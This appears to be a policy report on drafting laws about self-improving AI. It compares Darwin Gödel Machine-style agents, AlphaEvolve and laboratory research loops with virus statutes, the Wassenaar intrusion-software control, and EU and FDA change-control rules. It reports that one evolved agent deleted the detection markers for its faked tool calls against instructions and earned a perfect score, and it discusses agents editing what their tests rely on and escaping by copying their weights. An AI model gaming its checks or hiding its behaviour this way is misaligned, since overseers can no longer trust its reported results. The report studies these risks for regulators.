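The detection code was hidden from the agents in this experiment. Gaming of this kind happened more often when they could see it. In the main runs, o1 could see the benchmark's private tests while suggesting improvements, which would have made cheating easy, but the researchers inspected the logs and modifications and found no hard-coded answers.

The agent that removed the markers was the most improved in the experiment by score, so it would qualify as self-improving under a law that required only "an increase in measured capability". If the law required real improvement, a regulator would have to examine the code. The episode also shows a weakness in relying on a test to approve changes, because a system that can edit its own scaffold may be able to edit part of what the test relies on.

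### Whether the Darwin Gödel Machine is recursive

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses some of its gains to improve itself further. The starting agent had to overwrite a whole file to change one line of it. After one agent gained a text-replacement tool, its descendants used the tool to edit themselves, and a large share of the later progress on SWE-bench came from those descendants. The evolved agents also became better at modifying agents without breaking them. In the full system, 51.3 per cent of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the starting agent made every change.

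That satisfies the test in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, because a change that the system keeps alters how it makes the next one. On a fair reading, it also satisfies the test in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, since the editing tools are part of the procedure that generates updates, even though the procedures that evaluate and admit them are fixed. By Anthropic's stricter definition, the system is not recursive, because it trains no successor model. It also does not meet the criterion of self-sustaining acceleration, because the results do not show each round of gains exceeding the last, and the frozen model limits what a better scaffold can achieve.

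As with the self-compiling compiler, a court would also have to decide whether a modified copy counts as self-modification, because the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps the parent unchanged in its archive. That question does not arise for other systems of the same family. The Gödel Agent, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes alongside the Darwin Gödel Machine, replaces its own functions in memory while it is running. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while solving a task.

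### The successors of 2026

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, from researchers at KAUST in Saudi Arabia, changes how the search picks parent agents. A high-scoring agent may have poor descendants, so the system estimates how well each agent's whole line of descent performs and favours the most productive lines. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists it with several similar systems, including Group-Evolving Agents from the University of California, Santa Barbara.

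The most significant successor for a drafter is the hyperagent, because it removes one of the fixed parts. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, researchers wrote the step that decides what to improve, and the agents cannot alter it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the agent that solves tasks and the agent that proposes improvements in a single program that can edit all of itself. The model inside stays frozen, and in the main experiments people still fixed the benchmark and the rule for choosing parents. The researchers also made a preliminary attempt to let the system improve that rule.

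The hyperagent was about as good at coding as the original Darwin Gödel Machine, rising from 14 to 34 per cent on the Polyglot training tasks. It did better than the original at predicting whether a conference had accepted or rejected a research paper, and at writing the reward function (the formula that scores a robot's behaviour during training) for a simulated four-legged robot. Over five runs, the original scored a median of zero on both tasks, while the hyperagent reached 0.71 on the papers and 0.37 on the robot. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had customised for each task scored 0.59 and 0.35, which was not a statistically significant difference from the hyperagent. So improving the improvement step automatically worked about as well as having people engineer it. The starting agent scored zero on the papers only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part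 of the gain on that task was trivial.

The researchers then tested whether the systems had become better at improving. They froze the part of an evolved agent that proposes changes and gave it 50 iterations to produce better agents for the unfamiliar task of grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Improvers that had evolved in the customised Darwin Gödel Machine produced almost no gain, while those that had evolved as hyperagents produced a substantial one and had developed general techniques such as keeping a memory between iterations and tracking performance. This suggests that what the older system learns about improving itself is mostly coding skill, which is also what its benchmark measures. The researchers say that they have not established self-accelerating improvement even for hyperagents.

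### Small loops that edit training code

None of these systems changes the model itself. Other programs change how models are trained, as a tuner or an AutoML system does, but use a language model to propose the changes. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy published one called autoresearch, and *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) describes what it did. Karpathy gave a coding agent 630 lines of Python for training a small language model and let it run for two days. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Together, these changes cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by about 11 per cent. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, ran the program overnight on a model of his own and reported a 19 per cent gain from 37 experiments.

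The set-up has three parts: one file that the agent may edit, one score that it must improve and a fixed time limit for each experiment. A text file lists what the agent must not change and when it must stop. Some critics said that this was AutoML again. Karpathy replied that earlier architecture searches were useless by comparison, because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can use the internet. Both sides are partly right, since the loop has the same outline as a tuner's but the agent does not choose its changes from a list.

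Autoresearch is not recursive, because its agent improves a different and much weaker model that never replaces the agent. If that model were a candidate for the agent's next version, the same 630 lines of code would be part of a recursive loop. A definition based only on the software would have to treat the two cases alike.

### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

AlphaEvolve is a well-documented case of an AI system speeding up the training of its own underlying model. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an agent that uses two of the company's Gemini models, a fast one to try many ideas and a more powerful one to supply better ideas. A person gives the system a problem, a first solution and a program that scores solutions. The Gemini models propose changes to the code, the scoring program runs each version, and a database stores the results and selects which versions go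 into the next request to the models.

Training Gemini involves multiplying large tables of numbers, which Google does on its chips with a specialised routine called a kernel. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up this work, which made the kernel 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. The two figures are consistent if the kernel took up about a twentieth of the training time, in which case speeding it up further could never have saved more than that twentieth.

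AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so this is a loop, but a weak one, because a model that costs 1 per cent less to train is not noticeably better at finding the next saving. The saving in staff time may matter more, since Google DeepMind says optimising a kernel now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work. AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit in a forthcoming Google AI chip, and a scheduling rule it found recovers 0.7 per cent of the computing power in Google's data centres.

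People still chose the goals. VentureBeat quoted Alexander Novikov, one of the researchers, on how the team looks for critical parts of the system to speed up, and reported that chip designers checked the circuit before accepting it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that users also typically supply the scoring program. But no one fixed the range of solutions. In its search for faster matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve made a chain of 15 changes that rewrote the method for adjusting weights, the weights' starting values, the measure of error and the hyperparameter search. An exemption for searches with a fixed score would cover AlphaEvolve, but not if it also required fixed options.

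Companies outside the frontier laboratories now use such tools too. Google Cloud reports that Klarna, a payments company, used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of its own models. A rule about AI that improves the training of AI would also apply to Klarna.

### The laboratory's research loop

The eighth test program combines practices that laboratories and their researchers have described separately. Karpathy expects every frontier laboratory to build a version, in which groups of agents try out ideas on small models, promising ideas move up to larger ones and people "(optionally) contribute on the edges". Put together with the working practices that Anthropic and OpenAI have described, the loop looks like this:

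1. Researchers choose a direction, such as cheaper training or better reasoning, and allocate chips to it.
2. Agents running on the company's current best model read earlier results, propose changes and edit the training code.
3. The agents train small models with and without each change and compare the scores.
4. Changes that work go on to larger experiments. An automated reviewer reads much of the code, and people look at part of it.
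5. The company trains a successor model with the accumulated changes. People decide whether to start this expensive run and, later, whether to release the result.
6. The successor replaces the old model inside the agents, and the loop begins again.

The other test programs lack step 6. The Darwin Gödel Machine completes a cycle in a few hours but can only rewrite the code around a frozen model. The laboratory's loop may take months to complete a cycle, but it replaces the model itself, which changes the agents' ability at every other step. A frozen model's ability therefore doesn't limit the loop, although chips, data and the growing difficulty of further progress still do.

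The loop is also hard to describe as one system. It includes the agents, the small experimental models, the reviewer, the training code, the successor and several hundred employees, and a company could truthfully say that no component modifies "itself". A definition would have to cover either the whole arrangement or the act of using one model to develop another.

The four programs compare as follows:

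| | AutoGPT | BabyAGI (2023) | Darwin Gödel Machine | Laboratory research loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Files and scripts written for the user, and stored notes | The task list and the stored results | The scaffold's code, in a new copy each time | Scaffold, training code and the weights of a successor model |
| Who approves | The user, for each command or batch; nobody in continuous mode | Nobody, once it has started | Nobody for single changes; a fixed test screens out broken agents | People for goals, large training runs and release; AI reviews much of the code |
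| What feeds back | Results within a run; notes between runs only if the user changes a setting | Earlier results shape later tasks | Better tools make the next changes | The successor model does the next round of research |
| Compute used | Calls to GPT-4 from an ordinary computer | Calls to a language model from an ordinary computer | About $22,000 for a SWE-bench run of two weeks, with no model training | Data-centre chips for many experiments, then a full training run |

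## Computer virus laws and the intrusion software control

Legislators faced a similar drafting problem long before AI systems could write code. Computer viruses and ordinary updaters both change code without anyone approving the changes, so a law against viruses has to avoid banning updaters. US state statutes on "computer contaminants" and a 2013 export control on "intrusion software" were attempts to do this.

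### California's computer contaminant

Section 502 of California's Penal Code makes it a crime to knowingly introduce a computer contaminant into any computer. Justia's *CA Penal Code § 502* (2024) reproduces the current text, which defines a contaminant as a set of instructions "designed to modify, damage, destroy, record, or transmit information" in a computer "without the intent or permission of the owner of the information". Its examples include viruses and worms, which it describes as "self-replicating or self-propagating". The California Legislature's *AB 22* (2009) contains the same definition. A first offence that causes no injury carries a fine of up to $5,000, up to a year in jail, or both.

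The verbs in the definition cover nearly all software, since even a word processor modifies information when it saves a file. The mention of replication does not narrow the definition, because it is only an example, and harmless programs also copy themselves. A contaminant therefore differs from other software only in lacking the owner's permission.

An administrator at a company might run an installer that copies itself across 200 office computers, replaces old files and changes settings. A backup tool might then read every file and send copies to a server, including a copy of itself. A worm that arrives in an email attachment might also spread across the network, replace files and send documents to a server. The three programs do much the same things, but the company that owns the files agreed only to the first two.

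Most of the other offences in section 502 mention permission, such as altering data "without permission". The contaminant offence does not, because the definition of a contaminant already includes that condition. Read literally, the offence therefore covers even a hobbyist who infects their own laptop with a live virus to study it. The virus is still a contaminant, since its author designed it to work without owners' permission, and "any computer" includes the hobbyist's. A professional researcher would be exempt, because the section does not punish acts that are reasonably necessary to a person's lawful work.

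Other statutes express the same qualifier in different words. Nevada's definition of a contaminant refers to the owner's "knowledge or consent", and the Texas definition of a virus begins with an "unwanted" program. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who send out code and intentionally cause damage "without authorization", and the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies to "unauthorised" acts.

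### The Wassenaar definition of intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states, 41 in 2015, that agree on lists of weapons and sensitive goods. Each member requires export licences for the listed items under its own law. In December 2013 the members extended the lists to tools for breaking into computers, mainly to restrict the sale of commercial surveillance systems.

The original definition of intrusion software, in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *WA-LIST (14) 2* (2015), covers software "specially designed or modified" to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus products, or to defeat a computer's protective countermeasures. The software must also extract data, modify system or user data, or carry out a "modification of the standard execution path of a program or process" so that external instructions can run.

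A program's execution path is the order in which it carries out its instructions. Suppose a program reserves memory for a 64-character name, and the address of the next instruction to run is stored just beyond that space. If the program does not check the name's length, an attacker can send a longer name whose last characters overwrite the address, so that the program jumps to instructions the attacker supplied. One common protection stops the processor from running anything in memory meant for data. Another places parts of the program at random addresses, so the attacker does not know where to jump. Software that gets past these protections and redirects the program meets the definition.

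The words about the execution path also describe ordinary software. A debugger pauses a program, changes its memory and can resume it at a different point. A browser's just-in-time compiler turns code from a website into machine instructions, writes them into memory and runs them. The definition leaves such programs out by covering only software designed to evade detection or defeat protection, and by expressly excluding debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, copy-protection software and a few other products.

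The word "standard" is another weakness. A program's code permits every path that some input can produce, including the attacker's, so an inspector cannot find the standard path by reading the code. The word can only mean the path the developer intended, so a test that looks technical depends on the developer's intention.

Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* explains that the control applies to the software people use to create, deliver and instruct intrusion software. It does not apply to intrusion software itself. A surveillance company would need a licence to export the console from which police control infected phones, but not to export the program on the phones. The control also covers "technology", meaning technical know-how, for developing intrusion software, and this part caused the most trouble.

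### The 2015 proposal and the objections

On 20 May 2015, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* to require licences for exporting items under the intrusion software control to every country except Canada. The bureau said the control would cover penetration testing products, which companies use to attack their own networks and find weaknesses. It also interpreted "technology" to include "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". The bureau would normally refuse licences for tools that supported zero-day exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker.

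Security companies objected that testers and criminals use the same techniques and often the same programs. Testers differ from criminals in having the network owner's agreement to the attack, but the 2013 definition did not mention the owner.

The second objection concerned vulnerability reports. A researcher in Texas might find a flaw in a German company's router, write a page on how to trigger it and attach a short program as proof. The page is know-how for developing intrusion software, so under the proposal the researcher could have needed a licence to email it to Germany. US export rules do not cover published information, so the researcher could have posted the flaw for everyone, including criminals, without a licence.

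The definition excluded debuggers by name, but researchers also write small tools that work like debuggers, and a list of exempt products protects these only if they fit one of the names. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* adds that the control on technology would have covered proof-of-concept exploits and automated vulnerability generators. A commentary in Just Security accepted that the members had tried to separate exploits from surveillance software, but it too called the definition "fairly broad".

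The bureau had asked companies whether the rule would harm legitimate research. So many opposed it that the Commerce Department withdrew the proposal, according to Lawfare, and in March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker promised to seek the removal of the intrusion software controls.

### How the members repaired the control

The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement kept the intrusion software controls, but by the end of 2016 they had replaced "operation" and "communication with" with "command and control", as slides in the Arrangement's *Changes Made to the Lists* show. The new wording fits a surveillance console better than a researcher's script. The members declined the wider changes that the United States wanted, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement*.

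The main fix came a year later, in the lists that the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017) dates to 7 December 2017. Dechert's *Export Controls* (2017), a law firm's summary, describes two new exemptions. One covers know-how exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. The other covers software that only provides updates, if the update operates "only with the authorisation of the owner or administrator" and the updated program is not itself intrusion software or a tool for producing or controlling it.

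The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) contains both exemptions, but its definition of intrusion software is almost identical to the original. The members kept the flawed definition and made the control workable by adding exemptions, one of which depends on the owner's permission.

The United States took the same approach in the interim final rule it published in the Federal Register (2021) on 21 October 2021. The rule took effect on 7 March 2022, after a delay reported in Mohawk Global's *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March* (2022). The rule created a licence exception that allows exports to most destinations. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022), exporters lose the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item to compromise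 a system "without authorization by the owner, operator or administrator".

### The test programs under both definitions

| Program | Computer contaminant (California) | Intrusion software control |
|---|---|---|
| Self-updating program | Not caught, if the owner agreed to updates | Not caught; an express exemption has removed any doubt since 2017 |
| Self-compiling compiler | Not caught | Not caught |
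| Hyperparameter tuner | Not caught | Not caught |
| AutoML system | Not caught | Not caught |
| AutoGPT | Unclear if it changes data on other people's computers | Not caught |
| BabyAGI (2023) | Not caught | Not caught |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Not caught | Not caught |
| Laboratory research loop | Not caught | Not caught |

Whether a compiler meets California's definition of a "computer contaminant" depends on what it adds to its output. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described a compiler that secretly inserts a back door into a login program. It also inserts the code that does this into each new version of itself, even though the source code looks clean. That compiler fits the definition because it replicates instructions that its users never agreed to. It does not improve itself, and ordinary compilers also compile new versions of themselves.

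AutoGPT is harder to classify because its user lets it run without knowing which commands the model will choose. If the model logs in to someone else's website and deletes records, the website's owner has not agreed, but nobody designed AutoGPT to do that. Section 502 requires both that the contaminant be designed to do such things and that a person knowingly introduce it.

The same gap appeared when a Darwin Gödel Machine agent deleted the markers that revealed its imitated tool calls. The researchers owned the code and had set the system up to rewrite its scaffold, but they had told the agents to leave the markers alone, so the deletion lacked their permission. The agent also came close to being software "modified to avoid detection" by a monitoring tool. It is unclear whether either law applies to a modification that a language model devised, because the drafters had human programmers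 in mind.

### Why permission fails for a laboratory

The permission qualifier works when one person's program threatens another person's computer, because the potential victim can refuse permission. In a laboratory's research loop, the company owns the code, the weights and the experimental results, so it can permit every change. This is true even if the company rents the chips, because California's definition refers to the owner of the information. The people whom a runaway system might harm own none of that information, so their refusal has no effect under the law.

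Permission would matter if the self-improvement loop spread beyond the laboratory. An agent that copied its weights to a stranger's server would be behaving like a worm, without the owner's permission. But a prosecutor would still have to find someone who knowingly introduced the agent there. The law would also apply only after the agent escaped, while a ban on recursive self-improvement aims to prevent the system from reaching that point.

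A drafter could require permission from someone other than the owner. Some proposed AI bans rely on human approval, which changes little if the approver works for the laboratory. A regulator's licence avoids that problem, but the statute must then define which projects need a licence without relying on permission.

### Purpose, exclusions and the tool that is also the product

The Wassenaar control's "specially designed" test would only partly work for self-improving software. It suits a scaffold that a laboratory builds to run training experiments for its next model, because the code and project plans show the scaffold's purpose, but it does not suit the general-purpose model inside. The Wassenaar control already has this weakness, since it does not cover a general model that can write working exploits unless someone specially designed or modified the model for that work. An AI statute with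 the same wording could restrict the scaffold but not the model, and a laboratory could then avoid the restriction by moving its research instructions from specialised code into ordinary prompts.

Express exclusions transfer better, and the 2017 exemption for updates is a good model because it depends on the result of the update. An AI statute could likewise exempt updaters, compilers and tuners unless they produce or improve a model above a set capability or training cost. This would exempt a tuner working on a small photograph sorter but not one working on the successor to a frontier model. Exemptions for an activity, such as vulnerability disclosure, are riskier to copy, because an equivalent exemption for "research" would cover the laboratory's self-improvement loop, which consists of research.

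The export trigger does not carry over to AI law, because a laboratory can run its research loop without sending anything abroad. The distinction between intrusion software and the tools that produce it does not carry over either. Some programs are both, and guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security treats them as intrusion software, which the control does not restrict. Such programs are a special case in computer security, but in a research loop every successor model is both a product and a tool, since the laboratory's agents help to produce it and it then helps to produce the next one. If an AI law restricted the tools and adopted the same rule for models that are both, it would exempt the model at the centre of the loop.

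## Machinery, medical device and AI rules for systems that change after sale

A permission test cannot restrain a laboratory that owns everything it changes. Product safety law instead tests whether the maker foresaw the change. An assessment of a product before sale is of little use if the software later turns the product into something else. Under EU machinery law, the EU's AI Act and US medical device law, the maker therefore describes in advance how the product may change, and a change beyond that description can require a new assessment.

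### Self-evolving safety components

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, replaces an older directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Annex I lists the products that need the strictest checks. One entry covers safety components that rely on machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and the next covers machines with such a system built in. A safety function protects against a risk, which may grow if the function fails.

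A light curtain is a row of beams that stops a robot arm when a person breaks one. Its manufacturer may certify it without outside help if it follows European standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Suppose a competitor sells a camera with a neural network that recognises people near the arm. If the network has self-evolving behaviour, the competitor must use a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess products, whatever standards it follows.

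The regulation also limits what such software may do once the machine is in use. The manufacturer must assess hazards it can foresee from the "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour. The control system must keep the machine within its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. The system must prevent changes to its own settings or rules that could create a hazard, including changes it makes while learning. A warehouse robot could learn a quicker route between two shelves, but it could not learn to brake later for people if that put them in danger.

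### Whether a frozen model evolves

The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", so it is unclear whether the phrase covers a network whose weights are fixed after training and before sale. Most manufacturers build their products this way, and the uncertainty therefore affects the largest group of AI safety components.

Lawyers and testing companies disagree about whether the category covers these frozen models. Launer and Karrasch (2026), in *Die EU-Maschinenverordnung*, a presentation for the law firm Osborne Clarke, conclude that it excludes a system that has finished training and no longer develops. The Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* uses a working definition that covers any machine-learning software that generalises from data, whether training happens before or during operation. The testing company Intertek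 (2025) also includes frozen models, arguing that the way they learned makes them unpredictable. Each side has a commercial interest in its answer. The lawyers advise machinery manufacturers, who would save money under the narrow reading, while the institute and Intertek sell services that would be in greater demand under the broad one.

The signed text of the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) can be read as applying its strict checks to frozen networks, which no longer learn, or as exempting them. One of its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose, justifies the checks by citing features such as opacity and dependence on data, which frozen networks share with networks that keep learning. Another recital exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated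 functions". A frozen network meets the first condition but arguably fails the second, because nobody programmed its rules.

The Commission's 2021 proposal covered every AI system that ensures a safety function, so the legislators plainly meant to leave some AI out of the final regulation. They may have meant to exclude frozen networks, or only programs that follow hand-written rules. Excluding frozen networks fits the ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" better, and it explains why the regulation discusses evolution over a machine's life. Covering them fits the stated reasons for the checks.

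Manufacturers may not get an official answer before the regulation applies. The Commission is preparing a guide, but none of the four chapters it had published by November 2026 covers AI safety functions. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the editors had not yet fully approved the drafts on that subject. The Commission's guide will not be binding. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), officials explained that binding interpretation is a matter for the Court of Justice. At the same meeting, a representative of the European standards bodies said that few machines seemed to use AI-based safety systems, so the dispute has affected few products so far.

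A ban on "self-improving AI" could be ambiguous in the same way, because "self-" can describe either how software acquired its behaviour or what it will do next. If automatic training before sale counts as self-improvement, the ban would cover almost every neural network in use, including a photo sorter that has not changed in years.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act in July 2026. It keeps the words "self-evolving behaviour" and the January 2027 date but changes where manufacturers will find their AI obligations. Machines with high-risk AI would have had to satisfy the AI Act directly, alongside the Machinery Regulation. Instead, the Commission must now write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. In its own *Digital Omnibus on AI*, KAN, a German body that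 represents workplace safety interests in standard-setting, describes this move as a late and long-contested addition.

The new machinery requirements must reflect the AI Act's technical rules for high-risk systems, but the Commission does not have to copy the Act's rule on which later changes need a new assessment. Machines therefore keep their own, narrower test for a "substantial modification". A change meets this test only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it calls for new protective measures, such as a guard that requires alterations to the safety controls. A change that a machine makes to itself would not count if it increases a risk without needing any such measure.

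### Adaptiveness in the AI Act

Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines an AI system partly as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". A recital describes adaptiveness as the ability to learn, and so change, while in use. Mücke and Hubert (2025) conclude that YOLO, a widely used network for recognising objects in images, lacks adaptiveness because its developers train it once, before use. The word "may" implies that adaptiveness is optional, and the Commission takes the same view in its 2025 guidelines on the definition. A program can therefore count as an AI system with or without it.

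Continued learning matters more in the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which it calls feedback loops. For example, a recruitment tool that learns from a company's hiring decisions might rank graduates of one university slightly too high. Recruiters would then interview and hire more of them, and the tool would learn from those hires to rank that university's graduates even higher.

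Article 15(4) concerns feedback that reinforces a system's errors, which differs from the kind that drafters of AI bans worry about. A system that became more accurate and more capable with every round of feedback could fully comply with the article.

Article 43(4) is closer to self-improvement. It requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a substantial modification, which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning, and to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

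The 2026 amendment also postponed the high-risk rules, which now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the AI Act, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The amendment adds codes that show which kinds of AI an outside assessor is qualified to check, with one code for systems that process images and another for "AI systems that learn from their environment". The AI Act therefore distinguishes systems that keep learning from those that have finished learning, a distinction the Machinery Regulation leaves unclear.

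### Locked and adaptive medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) drew a similar distinction in a 2019 discussion paper. A locked algorithm gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use, while an adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process. A language model whose weights never change can fit neither definition. It does not learn from use, but it usually picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently twice.

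The distinction between locked and adaptive models also doesn't show how much a device changes. A manufacturer can retrain a locked model every month and send the new version to every hospital, while an adaptive one might adjust a single threshold. Both can end up very different from the version the FDA examined. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* summarises the ordinary rule, under which a manufacturer must make a new submission for each significant modification. A model that improves every few weeks would need a constant stream of submissions.

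European practice was stricter still. Before the AI Act passed, *Market access of continuous learning AI systems in medicine*, a recommendation from the German engineering association VDE, objected that continuously learning devices could not reach the market. It proposed that assessors approve the intended changes before a device goes into service.

The US Congress adopted the same idea in December 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer may include a predetermined change control plan in its application, and if the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make changes consistent with it without another submission. The device must also be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company cannot get an inadequate device approved by promising later improvements.

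The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which updates a December 2024 version. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists the three parts of a plan: a description of the modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA recommends that companies propose only a limited number of modifications, each specific enough to verify.

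An earlier draft of the guidance covered only machine learning, whereas the final version covers all AI-enabled device software (Baumhardt, 2025, *Small Change*). According to King & Spalding, a separate FDA draft from August 2024 applies change control to devices without AI. Change control therefore does not depend on a good definition of AI, which makes it attractive to drafters who lack one.

### A diagnostic model inside and outside its plan

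Suppose a company sells software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of adults' retinas. In a hypothetical test on 1,000 patients with the disease and 4,000 without it, the software finds 90 per cent of the cases (its sensitivity) and clears 88 per cent of those without it (its specificity).

The company's plan allows it to retrain the same network on photographs from new clinics and on photographs from two named new cameras. Each version must pass a test on patients whose photographs the company has kept out of training. Specificity must be at least 86 per cent. For sensitivity, the company must allow for luck in the choice of patients, so the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval must be at least 87 per cent. If p is the measured sensitivity and n the number of patients with the disease, the lower end is approximately

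p − 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

The company then develops four updates:

| Update | Test result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on photographs from new clinics | Sensitivity 92%, lower end 90.3%; specificity 89% | The company releases it without a new submission and records the change |
| A second retraining of the same kind | Sensitivity 88%, lower end 86.0%; specificity 91% | The plan allows this kind of change, but the version fails the test and the company cannot release it under the plan |
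| Retraining for use on children | Sensitivity 94%, specificity 92% | The plan covers only adults, so the company needs a new submission |
| Retraining to detect glaucoma as well | 95% of glaucoma cases found | The software has a new purpose, so the company needs a new submission |

Improved performance alone does not determine whether a change needs a submission. The updates for children and for glaucoma have the best scores in the table, but both need one because the FDA has not considered whether the test is suitable for children or what happens to patients after a false glaucoma alarm.

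The results would be similar under the AI Act. If the company had described the planned retraining in its first assessment, the successful update would not be a substantial modification, but changing the purpose to include glaucoma would be one. According to guidance from the EU's coordination group for medical devices (MDCG, 2025), medical devices remain directly subject to the AI Act alongside EU device law, and the device manufacturer is the AI Act's "provider".

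The plan has a fixed floor because, if each version only had to come within one percentage point of its predecessor, five updates could lower sensitivity from 90 to 85 per cent without any of them failing. Section 515C guards against a related kind of drift. Many US devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. Companies must make that comparison with the version that the FDA originally cleared or approved, not one changed under a plan. A law on AI development would need a similar fixed reference point, because a limit on the improvement from one model to the next would allow any total improvement over enough small steps.

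### Declaring a range of change

The three laws differ in detail but share a method:

| | Machinery Regulation | AI Act, high-risk systems | US device law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the maker declares changes | Risk assessment and technical documents | First conformity assessment and technical documents | A plan that the FDA approves |
| What triggers a new assessment | An unplanned change that adds to a risk and needs new protective measures | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the purpose | A significant change outside the plan |
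| Who checks the declaration | A notified body for the strictest categories, otherwise often the manufacturer | An outside body or the provider, depending on the system | The FDA |

With this method, an inspector compares the version in use with the maker's file and looks for changes that the file does not allow. The inspector does not have to decide whether the software improves itself. The method suits ordinary software well, because a browser company can describe its update process and an engineer can state the range in which a tuner will search. The maker knows the product better than a legislator does, so it is sensible to make the maker write the description.

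The maker also has a reason to write the plan as broadly as possible, because a plan to "improve any part of the system" would make every change a declared one. The FDA addresses this by recommending that a plan contain a few specific modifications, and it can reject a plan that is too vague. The EU relies more on outside bodies, or on providers assessing their own systems. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) reports criticism from scholars that the private bodies have contracts with the companies they assess. A frontier laboratory would have much more to gain from a lenient assessor than a maker of light curtains does. An AI statute that used this method would therefore need a public regulator to approve the range of changes, as in the stage-by-stage approval of the UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill.

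### Whether anyone could declare a Darwin Gödel Machine

A predetermined change control plan works because someone can predict the changes. That is very hard with the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own scaffold and tests the results. Suppose the eye-disease company added such a system to rewrite the code around its network. The company could not list the rewrites in advance, because a language model would generate them. In its plan, it could say only that the system will propose changes to the code, which is too vague for the FDA to verify.

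The company might declare the result and leave the changes open, so that any rewrite is acceptable if the software still passes the accuracy test. Article 43(4) makes this doubtful in Europe, since the provider must determine in advance both the changes to the system and its performance. It would also be unsafe, because a rewrite could keep sensitivity at 92 per cent and start sending patients' photographs to another server, which the test would not detect. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that deleted the markers for detecting its imitated tool calls similarly earned a perfect score. A test can limit such a system only if the system cannot edit the test or anything the test relies on.

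The "movement space" in the Machinery Regulation suggests a better approach. A steel cage and a separate speed limiter restrict where a robot arm can reach and how fast it can move, whatever code controls it. A manufacturer could therefore let a self-rewriting program control the arm and declare the arm's limits without predicting what code the program will write. The manufacturer would still have to show that no change the program makes to its own settings could create a hazard, which is feasible only if the cage and the limiter deal with every hazard. So a Darwin Gödel Machine could qualify if someone could list all its possible effects on the outside world. That is realistic for an arm in a cage, but not for agents that write the training code for a successor model, because the effects of their work include whatever the new model can do.

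It would be much easier for a company to run the Darwin Gödel Machine in-house, freeze the best agent and submit it as an ordinary product. The assessor would examine the frozen agent, and the rules on changes after sale would not apply to the weeks of self-modification that produced it.

### Products and research

That option exists because the three laws apply to products. The Machinery Regulation applies when someone sells a machine or first puts it to use, and it exempts machines specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories. The FDA's rules cover medical devices, so they don't apply to a company that trains a general-purpose model for its own use. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on AI systems and models before anyone places them on the market or puts them into service.

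The AI Act can cover systems used only inside a company, because a company can put a system into service for its own use. A laboratory in the EU might be doing this if its agents write its training code. But the high-risk rules would not apply, because the act's list of high-risk uses does not include AI research. The laboratory would therefore have no duty under those rules to declare how the agents, or the models they help to train, may change.

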